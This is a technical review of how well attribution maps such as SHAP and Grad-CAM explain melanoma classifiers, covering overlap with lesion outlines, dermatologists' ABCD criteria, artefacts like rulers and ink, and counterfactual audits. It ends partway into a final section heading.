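EvalAttAI ranks pixels by the magnitude of their attribution. On a SHAP map, that would delete strongly negative (deep blue) pixels along with positive (red) ones. Deleting blue pixels tends to raise the score, which makes an accurate map look poor.

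The clearest results for expected gradients come from the 2020 comparison of references, though results for related methods are easier to find. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) compares four attribution methods on classifiers of everyday photographs and of lymph-node slides. DeepLIFT came first in six of eight comparisons and integrated gradients in the other two. Attributions to a hidden layer did better than attributions to the pixels in six of the eight, which gives some support for SHAP's option of explaining a hidden layer. But the study filled deleted pixels with the same grey it used as the reference image, which may have favoured DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

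The deletion and insertion tests are still widely used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on them. A good score from such a method shows little about the map except that the training worked.

Suppressors pass these tests too. In the two-feature problem, Wilming and colleagues measured how much the classifier's squared error grows when a feature is removed. With the values above, it grows by 1.02 for the informative feature and by 0.25 for the suppressor. The test correctly shows that the classifier depends on the suppressor, but taking this as proof that the highlighted feature indicates disease is the same mistake as reading the map that way.

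A more basic weakness is that covering part of a lesion with a grey square produces an image unlike any in the training photographs. If the score falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting erratically to an unfamiliar image. The fill can even act as evidence, as when blacking out part of a lesion raises the score of a classifier that responds to darkness.

*Poly-CAM* (2022) fills the removed region with a blurred copy of the photograph, which softens the hard edges but barely removes a smooth feature such as a blue-white veil. It also recommends judging the maps by eye as the final standard, which is poor advice for skin lesions because maps from scrambled networks can outline the lesion just as neatly. Remove and Retrain trains a new network on photographs that already contain the blanks, so the blanks are no longer unfamiliar. But the result applies to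 the new network, which may have learned to use whatever information the blanks left.

A more informative occlusion test for the ruler would use several fills, such as skin from the same photograph and skin from other photographs, and would also cover equally large areas of plain skin as a control. If all the fills lower the logit by about 0.6 and covering the control areas leaves it unchanged, the attribution predicted the effect well for this photograph. If the drop ranges from 0 to 1.5 depending on the fill, removing the ruler has no single effect for the map to predict.

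## Do highlighted regions show that a classifier uses dermatologists' criteria?

Highlighted regions alone do not show that a classifier uses dermatologists' criteria. A map can highlight a centred lesion by default, and it does not identify which of the lesion's properties raised the score. Researchers often infer that the classifier uses these criteria anyway, as Sravani and Koppu did when they interpreted their SHAP maps as showing signs from the ABCD rule. Several studies can be used to check that inference, most of them with Grad-CAM and one with the SHAP gradient explainer.

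### A circle that ignores the photograph

In September 2026, Pınar and colleagues compared attribution maps with a shape that has nothing to do with the image. They took the network with the highest balanced accuracy of their six and computed maps for 300 photographs outside its training data. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients. They kept the strongest fifth of each map and measured its match with the lesion by the intersection over union:

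$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the highlighted area and $B$ is the lesion. The value is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. For comparison, the team placed the same circle in the centre of every photograph, with a radius derived from the average lesion area.

| Highlighted area | Mean IoU with the lesion |
|---|---|
| Fixed circle | 0.4745 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.3512 |
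| Score-CAM | 0.3351 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2531 |

The circle does well because lesions are large and roughly centred. For example, a round lesion with a radius of 70 pixels fills 31% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and a circle of the same size centred 40 pixels away still has an IoU of 0.47 with it. Pınar and colleagues note that other authors have presented values between 0.4 and 0.5 as evidence that a network attends to the lesion. Without a baseline like the circle, such values are not evidence of this. The team made the same claim in an earlier draft of their own paper, calling it critical for clinical credibility, but later withdrew it.

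They also write that the evidence now "points the other way", but the numbers don't support a claim that strong. The circle's size came from the lesion outlines, while only the strongest fifth of each map counted. If that means the brightest fifth of the pixels, a map entirely inside the example lesion cannot have an IoU above 0.65. If it means the brightest pixels that together hold a fifth of the map's total, the area is even smaller. A map that marks only a blue-white veil covering a quarter of the lesion has an IoU of 0.25, the same as Grad-CAM's average, even though every highlighted pixel is on the lesion.

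Some maps missed the lesion. For one actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, Score-CAM put its strongest values in the corners of the photograph and scored 0.000. The network had misclassified that lesion.

The study included four example maps from LIME but did not test SHAP pixel maps. LIME hides random patches of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. In two of the LIME maps, the core of the lesion counted against the predicted diagnosis, and the support came from the surrounding skin.

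### The gradient explainer scored against lesion outlines

Ieracitano, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *TIxAI*, did test SHAP's GradientExplainer, with 100 background images. They trained six classifiers to tell melanoma, nevus and seborrheic keratosis (a benign growth) apart on 2,325 dermoscopic images, after removing photographs with ink, rulers, bubbles and similar artefacts. They rescaled each map to values $h_i$ between 0 and 1 and subtracted the average outside the lesion from the average inside it:

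$$T = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} h_i - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h_i$$

$L$ is the set of pixels inside an expert's outline of the lesion, and $S$ is the rest of the image. Ieracitano and colleagues propose $T$ as an index of how far to trust a classifier. For Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion, $T$ was mostly positive, and lower for the two least accurate classifiers. For SHAP, $T$ was close to zero for all six classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 65% to 88%.

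They say the zeros arise because SHAP treats every pixel separately, which dilutes the credit across lesion and skin, but the rescaling may matter more. If they mapped the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, a pixel with no attribution would end up near 0.5, and the strongest evidence against the diagnosis would end up at 0, as if it were irrelevant.

Suppose a map's values run from −0.010 to +0.010. Half of the 15,000 lesion pixels have +0.0012, the other half have −0.0010, and the skin has zero. The lesion's region attribution is then +1.5, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4.5 if the score is the logit of a two-class network. After rescaling, the lesion averages 0.505 and the skin 0.500, so $T$ is 0.005. $T$ can therefore be near zero even when the network's decision depends entirely on the lesion.

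The positive values for the other methods also need a baseline. The off-centre circle from the earlier example covers 64% of the lesion and 16% of the skin, so it would score 0.48 on this index even though it was drawn without using a network.

### Comparisons with dermatologists' marks

An outline of the whole lesion is a crude standard, since dermatologists look for particular structures within it. In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021) used 1,963 dermoscopic images in which experts had marked at least one of five structures: pigment network, negative network (pale lines around darker areas), globules, streaks and milia-like cysts (small whitish dots). They computed Grad-CAM maps for two classifiers, thresholded each map at eleven levels, and kept the level with the highest average IoU for each structure.

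Even so, the best average was 0.141, for the pigment network, and streaks reached at most 0.062. The best model built specifically to find these structures scored 0.307 in the 2018 ISIC challenge. As a no-skill baseline, highlighting an entire photograph scored 0.064 in the one example that Nunnari and colleagues work through.

This does not prove that the classifiers ignore streaks. One classifier's map had only 8 × 8 cells, each far wider than a streak, so it could not have matched the marks closely whatever the network used. The gradient explainer avoids this limit because it gives credit to individual pixels, but its speckled output would have to be summed by region first.

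Nunnari and colleagues also suggest that a poor match could warn doctors of an error. For their first classifier, the IoU was 0.135 for melanomas it recognized and 0.086 for those it missed. For the second, which was more accurate overall, the order reversed to 0.114 and 0.132, and the difference was not statistically significant. A low IoU is therefore of little use as a warning in a clinic, because its relation to errors depends on the choice of network.

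Dermatologists only partly agree on which features support a diagnosis, so a map cannot be expected to match all of them perfectly. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) used 524 ordinary photographs of six skin conditions, including acne and psoriasis but not melanoma. Eight dermatologists marked the features that supported their diagnoses. The benchmark compared each dermatologist's marks with the combined marks of the other seven, using an F1 score that is 1 for a perfect match. The dermatologists' average F1 was 0.66 (an IoU of about 0.49 for areas with sharp edges), while Grad-CAM maps from 11 networks scored between 0.35 and 0.46.

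Jalaboi (2023) notes in *Explainable Neural Networks for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* that dermatologists who agree on a diagnosis may explain it differently. So when a network's map differs from one expert's marks, the difference may be no larger than it would be between two dermatologists.

In the benchmark, better maps also did not always come with better diagnoses. Xception had the highest map score and was among the best networks at diagnosis, but NASNetMobile had the second-highest map score (0.44) and the worst F1 score for acne (0.50, against 0.80 for Xception). ResNet50 had one of the lowest map scores (0.35) but diagnosed acne nearly as well as Xception, with an F1 score of 0.77.

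All the networks matched the marks for small features, such as blackheads and pustules, better than the average dermatologist did. But that comparison counted only how much of each mark the map covered, so a wide Grad-CAM blob could score well on a pustule while also covering much of the skin around it.

#### Asymmetry, border and colour in 100 melanomas

*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the ABCD rule. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, graded 100 melanomas from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, border irregularity and variety of colour. They then graded maps of the same lesions from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, LIME and Eigen-CAM, without knowing which method had made each map. Eigen-CAM highlights the dominant pattern in the last layer without regard to the diagnosis.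 The dermatologists counted a map as asymmetric if its four quadrants differed, for example. Equal grades were total agreement, and grades one step apart were partial agreement. Total and partial agreement together reached 93.6% for Grad-CAM, and the team concluded that there is significant agreement between the maps and the features dermatologists use.

Partial agreement, meaning grades at most one step apart, is very easy to reach on a three-step scale. Giving every map the middle grade, 1, would score 100%, and random grades would score 78% (seven cases out of nine). For asymmetry and border together, Grad-CAM reached 92%. Its total agreement was 43%, compared with 33% for random grades.

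Colour needed a different procedure because a heat map always has many colours. The dermatologists compared the places where they saw abnormal colour with the hot areas of the map. In the paper's results table, Eigen-CAM matched best, with 37.5% total agreement and 2% disagreement. However, the dermatologists remarked that Eigen-CAM draws a rectangle over the central area, which makes it similar to the fixed circle. The paper's text ranks Grad-CAM first, with 40% total agreement and 6% disagreement, but those are Grad-CAM's figures for all three criteria combined.

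LIME had the highest total agreement on asymmetry, 57.5%, but Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspected this was a coincidence, because LIME cuts the lesion into irregular patches that are almost never symmetric and most melanomas are also asymmetric.

The study's design also favoured agreement between the maps and the dermatologists in two ways. Another network had cut away most of the surrounding skin before classification, so the maps had little besides the lesion to highlight. The sample also contained no moles, so the study could not show whether maps of symmetric moles would look just as asymmetric. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish whether the maps and the dermatologists rely on the same features.

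### Does focus on the lesion make a classifier more accurate?

If networks that focus on the lesion diagnose better, the location of the highlighted area might at least indicate a classifier's quality. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, January 2026) examined this with three versions of one network, InceptionV3. The first was trained on ordinary dermoscopic photographs. The second was trained on masked photographs, with everything outside the lesion replaced by white, and then on ordinary ones. The third started from the first and was trained further on a mixture of 75% ordinary and 25% masked photographs.

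For each version, one person sorted maps of 20 melanomas and 20 other lesions by eye into fully aligned with the lesion, partially aligned and misaligned. The maps came from Grad-CAM and from Sobol' and RISE, which both hide random parts of the image and track how the score changes. In the table, precision is the share of melanoma diagnoses that were right, and recall is the share of melanomas detected. The last three columns give the number of fully aligned maps out of 40.

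| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grad-CAM | Sobol' | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.810 | 0.687 | 0.743 | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Masked, then ordinary | 0.831 | 0.657 | 0.734 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Ordinary, then mixture | 0.853 | 0.719 | 0.780 | 8 | 22 | 19 |

Donde reports a clear correlation between attention to the lesion and accuracy, but it compares only three networks. The third version has more fully aligned maps than the first by every method, though with 40 images, only the rise from 13 to 22 for Sobol' is as large as about twice its standard error. The second version has more than twice as many aligned Grad-CAM maps as the first but a slightly lower F1 score. Both the first version and the best one have 17 misaligned Grad-CAM maps out of 40.

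The study does not show that the third version's change in focus caused its gain in F1 score over the first. The third version also had 15 additional passes through the training data, and no comparison network had the same extra training without masks. Donde also tried several settings for each version and kept the one with the best F1 score. Within the third version alone, mixtures with 50%, 75% and 90% ordinary photographs gave F1 scores of 0.673, 0.780 and 0.663. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is three times the gain over the first version, and the scores do not consistently rise or fall with the share of masked images.

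A causal test would train several networks on images with the skin around the lesion masked in white, and several others on images with an equally large random area masked. Everything else would be kept the same. Even a positive result would not show that the networks use dermatologists' criteria. Masking the surrounding skin could help simply by removing a distraction, and a network given only the lesion may still classify it by average colour alone.

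### Where the colour lies and what the network responds to

Asymmetry is a comparison between the two sides of a lesion, so no pixel is asymmetric by itself. Let $L$ and $R$ be the darkness of the left and right halves of a lesion, with healthy skin as 0, and consider two toy classifiers:

$$f_1 = |L - R|, \qquad f_2 = L - R$$

Suppose $L$ and $R$ measure how dark the left and right halves of a lesion are, with healthy skin at 0. One classifier measures asymmetry as $|L - R|$. Another uses $L - R$, which follows the absurd rule that dark pigment is suspicious on the left and reassuring on the right. Both give a lesion with $L = 0.8$ and $R = 0.5$ a score of 0.3. The left half is darker at every point between healthy skin and this lesion, so the two classifiers have the same gradients along that line. Expected gradients therefore credit the left half with +0.8 and the right half with −0.5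 in both cases.

The two maps are identical, red on the left and blue on the right, and neither looks like asymmetry. A doctor would probably conclude that the dark half is suspicious. Turning the photograph upside down distinguishes the classifiers, since the first still gives 0.3 and the second gives −0.3. Many teams train on rotated copies of their images, which makes a rule like the second unlikely, but the map doesn't show how a classifier was trained.

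If both halves of the lesion have a darkness of 0.8, the first classifier's score is zero, and so is every attribution computed with healthy skin as the baseline. The map is blank, even though a dermatologist would cite the symmetry as a reason to think the lesion is harmless.

Border irregularity has the same character. A common measure, which Pınar and colleagues also used, is

$$\frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

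where $P$ is the length of the outline and $A$ is the area of the lesion. It equals 1 for a circle and grows as the outline becomes more ragged. Both quantities belong to the lesion as a whole. Red pixels along the border could come from a network that responds to this ratio, but also from one that responds to any sharp change from brown to pink, which smooth moles have too.

A lesion that is evenly red in the SHAP map is just as ambiguous. A network could produce this map by responding to brown pigment, fine texture or size, because counting dark pixels gives credit to every dark pixel. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) contrasts this with photographs of cars, where a highlighted wheel or headlight is almost enough to identify the feature. In skin lesions, the visual signs overlap and are often spread over the whole image.

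To test whether a network uses asymmetry, a developer can replace one half of the lesion with a mirror image of the other and run the network again. This also changes the amount of dark pigment, so the test needs both versions, one made from each half. A network that relies on asymmetry should score both versions lower than the original image, whereas one that relies on darkness should score one higher and the other lower. The seam down the middle may also affect the score.

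### Testing named criteria directly

Concept-based explanations start from a named criterion and ask how the network responds to it. One kind uses concept activation vectors. Researchers collect images that show the concept, for instance an irregular border, and images that do not. They run all of them through the trained network, record the values in a hidden layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector $v$ is the direction from one group toward the other. The influence of the concept on one prediction is the rate at which the logit $z$ changes when the hidden values $a$ move in that direction:

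$$S = \nabla_a z \cdot v$$

A common summary is the share of images for which $S$ is positive. The method needs few labels, only 20 to 70 example images per concept according to *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023).

The small number of images is also a weakness. *MelanomaNet*, published in December 2025, uses a hidden layer with 1,280 values per image. With that many values, a linear classifier can almost always separate 140 images into any two groups of 70, even random ones, so finding a vector that separates them does not show that the network has learned the concept. The vector must also sort new images correctly, and *MelanomaNet* does not report how often its vectors do this for its four concepts (asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter).

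The paper's two worked examples fit the ABCD rule badly. For a melanoma that the network recognized with 100% confidence, large diameter scored +5.32, but the other three warning signs counted against melanoma, with −2.77 for asymmetry, −0.74 for multiple colours and −0.33 for an irregular border. For a nevus, large diameter scored +2.29 in favour of the benign diagnosis. Either the network does not follow the ABCD rule or the vectors do not capture the concepts, and nobody can tell which without checking the vectors. The paper also defines each score as a share of images, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the reported scores do not match its definition.

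Diameter is hard to measure reliably from images. *MelanomaNet* measures it in pixels, so the result depends on the magnification, and Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues left it out because most of their photographs had no scale.

*MelanomaNet* also reports a mean lesion attention of 0.60 as a sign that the network focuses on the lesion rather than the background. The formula averages the heat map over only the pixels inside the lesion, so a map with a value of 0.60 almost everywhere in the image would have the same score.

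#### Concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named features and then computes the diagnosis from that list alone, often as a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_j w_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is the predicted strength of feature $j$. The weights $w_j$ then show how each feature affects $z$. The SHAP gradient explainer can also attribute the prediction to these named features instead of to pixels.

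*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows such a list for a melanoma that its model recognized with a confidence of 0.70. A blue-white veil contributed +0.76, and the absence of uniform pigmentation with smooth borders contributed +1.03. The largest contribution, +5.0, came from "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". That item combines asymmetry, border and colour, so even this list does not show which of the three mattered.

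An ordinary deep network still produces the list from the image, and it can make mistakes. In an example from *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (2023), the model correctly diagnosed a melanoma although it had misjudged two of the features, regular streaks and regular dots and globules. The model therefore estimates each feature's contribution separately and builds its written explanation only from features that contributed positively. This makes the explanation more plausible but leaves out the evidence against the diagnosis. The paper supports its claim that the features follow the ABCD rule by noting that their highlighted regions coincide with the lesion, which raises the problem of the fixed circle again.

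#### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need labelled examples, and HAM10000 has no labels for the ABCD criteria. *SketchXplain* (2026) estimated them with simple image processing and drew a cue for each criterion. For colour variation, it highlights lesion pixels that differ from the lesion's average colour by more than one standard deviation in any colour channel. If the standard deviation is calculated separately for each lesion, even an almost uniform brown mole will have highlighted pixels, because some always lie more than one standard deviation from the average. A concept model trained on such labels learns the rule that produced them, which may differ from what a dermatologist means by "several colours".

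Pınar and colleagues removed "blue-white veil" and "pigment network atypia" from their analysis because both require an expert's reading, which HAM10000 does not include. They kept twelve features that a program can measure, including asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation, and tested whether combining these with the network's melanoma logit improved on the logit alone. On 299 images with 33 melanomas, the area under the ROC curve was 0.916 for the logit alone and 0.912 with the twelve features added.

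This result could mean that the network already uses asymmetry and colour as dermatologists do, so measuring them again adds nothing. It could equally mean that a program measures these features too poorly for them to be informative. A more direct test would be to predict the network's logit from the twelve features. If lesions with the same asymmetry, border and colour values still received very different logits, the network would have to be responding mostly to something else.

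## Can the maps expose a classifier that relies on rulers, ink or other artefacts?

An attribution map can expose a network that relies on a ruler or an ink mark, provided someone examines photographs that contain one. It is much worse at exposing cues that fill the whole image, such as lighting. A map can also highlight a ruler that hardly affects the diagnosis, so a highlighted artefact is a reason to test its effect by editing the photograph and running the network again.

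### Experiments with ink, rulers and hidden lesions

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Each lesion was shown without ink, with marks of the surgical ink gentian violet, and with those marks cropped out.

| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Area under the ROC curve |
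|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms for the same lesions. The researchers suspect that ink marks were more common on melanomas than on moles in the training images. Cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than uncropped ones without ink, so the surroundings may have caused some false alarms even when there was no ink. But cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the frame, which could itself affect the number of false alarms.

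Julia Winkler and colleagues did a similar experiment with rulers, superimposing scale bars on dermoscopic images (summarised in Physician's Weekly). With four of the bars, the share of benign lesions that the network classified correctly fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The share of melanomas detected did not change significantly.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks on photographs with the lesion hidden. They first blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette, then covered the silhouette with a black box. Finally, they enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 70% of the picture, to hide the lesion's size too.

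Networks trained on this last version still did much better than chance. Their area under the ROC curve exceeded the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had reached on 100 complete photographs, though the comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged different photographs. A network given only black images scored 0.5, so the visible strip must have contained clues to the diagnosis. The result also held when Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC images and tested on a separate teaching collection.

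This shows that the photographs contain such clues and that a network will use them if it has nothing else. A network that also receives the lesion may rely on them less.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted an image of a microscope lens into varying shares of the melanoma photographs from the same collection. As the share rose, the network's accuracy depended more on the lens.

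Artefacts can also make a cancer look harmless. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) covers networks that learned to associate coloured patches with the benign class. The patches appear beside some benign lesions in the ISIC data. In such a network, a patch beside a melanoma could lower the melanoma score. A SHAP map of that score should show the patch in blue, for negative credit, but a Grad-CAM map has no negative values and could leave it blank.

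### Artefacts that the maps have caught

In the ink experiment, heat maps made from plain gradients highlighted the blue markings as the source of the false alarms. A comparison of marked and unmarked photographs confirms that the ink was the cause, but the researchers had drawn it themselves and knew what to look for.

Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues studied a melanoma classifier without planting artefacts in the images. They trained an Inception-v4 network on ISIC photographs to separate melanomas from benign lesions, and its area under the ROC curve averaged 89.96% over six runs. They then applied four attribution methods (Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, LIME and SHAP) and three methods that explain predictions through concepts.

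The example maps cover a melanoma and a benign lesion that the network classified correctly, and one of each that it misclassified. Most of the attribution methods highlighted patches, gel bubbles, ruler marks or the skin around the lesion. The accuracy figure does not reveal this, because a network can score well by using artefacts that also occur in the test photographs. This is the best argument for making the maps, since looking at a few takes little effort and can prompt an investigation that the accuracy figure would not.

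Two of the concept methods, ACE and ICE, group similar image fragments without using labels. For the benign class, the fragments ICE ranked most important showed coloured patches and skin hair, which fits the finding that patches occur beside benign lesions. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues say that ACE and ICE reveal such biases faster than pixel maps because they describe a whole class instead of one photograph.

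The third concept method, CME, rebuilds the network's decisions as a decision tree over 25 dermoscopic features. The tree contains only those features, so it cannot show whether the network relies on rulers. The researchers warn that this could make a faulty network look sound.

Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues also compared the maps for photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. They reasoned that the maps should look alike if all the methods described the network accurately, but the maps differed. The methods measure different things and divide the image into different units, so this disagreement does not mean that all but one of the maps are wrong. Still, a developer using one method could suspect the ruler while a developer using another does not. They do not specify which SHAP explainer they used, and they did not edit the photographs to find out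 which maps were right.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Maps would be most valuable if they revealed a problem that nobody had thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, the hand networks had to estimate age, and only the X-rays of children before puberty had the tag.

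They then checked which networks had learned the cue by adding it to images that a network had put in another class and counting how often the answer switched to the class with the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Of these, integrated gradients is the most similar to the SHAP gradient explainer. The table gives its results for the tag as structural similarity (SSIM). The ideal map highlights only the tag.

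| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, image with a tag, against the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network, image with a tag, against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both networks against each other, image without a tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row supports the maps, because the tag stood out when a network relied on it. But the maps of normal networks also resembled the ideal map, and for dogs the two values are almost equal. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in the map of a dog photograph could hardly tell whether the network used it.

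A tag's pixels differ sharply from those in most reference images. Integrated gradients and the gradient explainer both tend to give such pixels large values, so the gradient explainer probably produces similar false alarms. But some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, since a tag can affect a network's output without changing the predicted class.

Attia and Mukherjee attribute the prominent ruler in their HAM10000 maps to a different mechanism. They say that Grad-CAM++ responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, the ruler could appear bright even if the classifier did not rely on it.

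The last row of the table simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. The maps from the two networks were not very similar, but ordinary retraining can also change a map. No map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

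They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the conditions warned participants about possible false cues. For networks that relied on a cue, the median answers were as follows:

| Help given | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 3 | 2 |

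The maps lowered the median from 4 to 3 with or without a warning, but 3 does not count as a rejection. Only the warned group that received concept scores rejected the faulty networks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown cues. In such tests, however, the researchers know which networks learned the cue. A developer with a single melanoma classifier has no copy without the cue to compare it with.

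### Why lighting, colour and sharpness leave no bright spot

A ruler stands out because its credit is concentrated on a few pixels. In the worked example with the melanoma logit, the ruler got +0.6 over 1,000 pixels, or 0.0006 per pixel. Suppose the network also adds 0.6 to the logit because the whole photograph has a pinkish tint. All 50,176 pixels share that credit, so each gets about 0.000012. If the deepest red on the plot stands for 0.0006, the tint appears at 2% of full colour, which is too faint to see.

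Adding up the pixels' SHAP values by region shows the effect, because the skin around the lesion would get +0.44 from the tint. But brown spots or fine texture could give the same total.

Sharpness is harder still, because its credit can land in a plausible place. Suppose the melanomas in a collection come from a camera with better focus, and the network measures focus by the contrast between neighbouring pixels, with the score $(x_1-x_2)^2$. At the edge of a lesion, let $x_1 = 0.2$ be a lesion pixel and $x_2 = 0.8$ the skin pixel beside it. With healthy skin as the reference, both pixels start at 0.8, and the lesion pixel gets

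$$(0.2-0.8)\int_0^1 2\,(-0.6\,\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.36$$

The skin pixel gets zero credit because it equals the reference. The network's prediction actually depends on the camera, but the map is red along the lesion's border, as if the prediction depended on how ragged the border is.

Real classifiers can rely on cues that have no particular location in the image. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that a melanoma classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, relied on reddish colour. Changing the hue cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%.

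Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, point out that properties such as overall brightness cannot be assigned to particular pixels. Their method instead tests thousands of words and ranks them by how strongly the matching direction inside the model affects its answer. For skin photographs, the ranking pointed to purple skin markings, and adding such markings to photographs confirmed the effect. The method failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, which is where maps work best, so the two approaches complement each other.

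### Altering photographs until the diagnosis changes

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an audit that alters photographs to find what would change a classifier's answer. These altered photographs are called counterfactual images. DeGrave worked with Su-In Lee, who co-wrote the original SHAP paper and helped to develop expected gradients. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, a University of Washington news article, Lee says that attribution maps suit many uses but not dermatology, because skin features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

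DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers: DeepDerm (a copy of a well-known academic classifier), ModelDerm (an early version of a system later approved in Europe), the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and SIIM-ISIC (modelled on the winner of a 2020 contest). For each, they trained one image generator on dermoscopic photographs and another on ordinary photographs.

A generator turns one photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Training teaches the generator to keep both versions realistic and close to the original while producing the required label. DeGrave and colleagues also changed an existing method so that the generator learns to alter a feature only if that moves the classifier's score in the desired direction. Without this change, a difference between the two versions might have been unrelated to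 the classifier's output.

The team discarded pairs with visible flaws or the wrong classifier output. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images in random order without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described in their own words what differed. The table summarises the main findings for dermoscopic photographs.

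| What differed | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma, except in ModelDerm |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Toward melanoma in DeepDerm and both phone apps |
| Blue-white veil | Toward melanoma, most clearly in SIIM-ISIC |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually toward benign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Toward melanoma or benign, depending on the classifier |
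| Pinker skin | Toward melanoma or benign, depending on the classifier |

ModelDerm had trained only on ordinary photographs, which may explain the exception in the first row.

DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness by shifting the colour of all 20,260 photographs in their ISIC set. Making the photographs pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the audit had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17, in DeepDerm. A similar experiment with brightness was inconclusive because the result depended on the brightening method.

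Some cues outside the lesion may be medically relevant rather than artefacts. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and DeGrave cites evidence that such damage is more common in skin near melanomas than in skin near moles. Bissoto and colleagues thought it unlikely that any medical information remained at the edges of their photographs, but sun damage may also account for some of what their networks learned there.

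#### What the audit can establish that a SHAP map cannot

The audit can identify a feature, such as the number of colours or a pink tint, and show that the classifier's output changes with it across many photographs. A SHAP map assigns numbers to positions in an image, so the reader has to work out which feature they reflect. DeGrave supposes that attribution maps would have missed most of the features in the table. That is plausible, but the audit did not test it by showing dermatologists SHAP maps of the same classifiers.

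Unlike the audit, the map divides one photograph's score into parts that add up, and it needs no image generator. The generators could also miss features that a map would show. DeGrave suspects that they rarely change the size of a lesion, and they give little information about rare objects such as stitches. The number of pairs in which a feature differed does not measure how strongly the feature affects the score. Because each pair can differ in several ways at once, the audit does not show how features interact.

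Changing one feature at a time is hard, even with a generator built for the purpose. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with a separate control for each of seven dermoscopic features. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 photographs, by 3.12 on average, and in all 6 trained on HAM10000. But the same control changed the blue-white veil more than it changed pigmentation, as scored by a separate network. Changing only the overall colour moved the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

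Rahman and colleagues also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels. These had learned nothing about melanoma, but some still showed statistically significant changes in response to the controls, so a small response could be mistaken for a finding without this comparison. The real classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly, after adjustment for how widely each classifier's scores vary.

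### From a suspicious map to a measured effect

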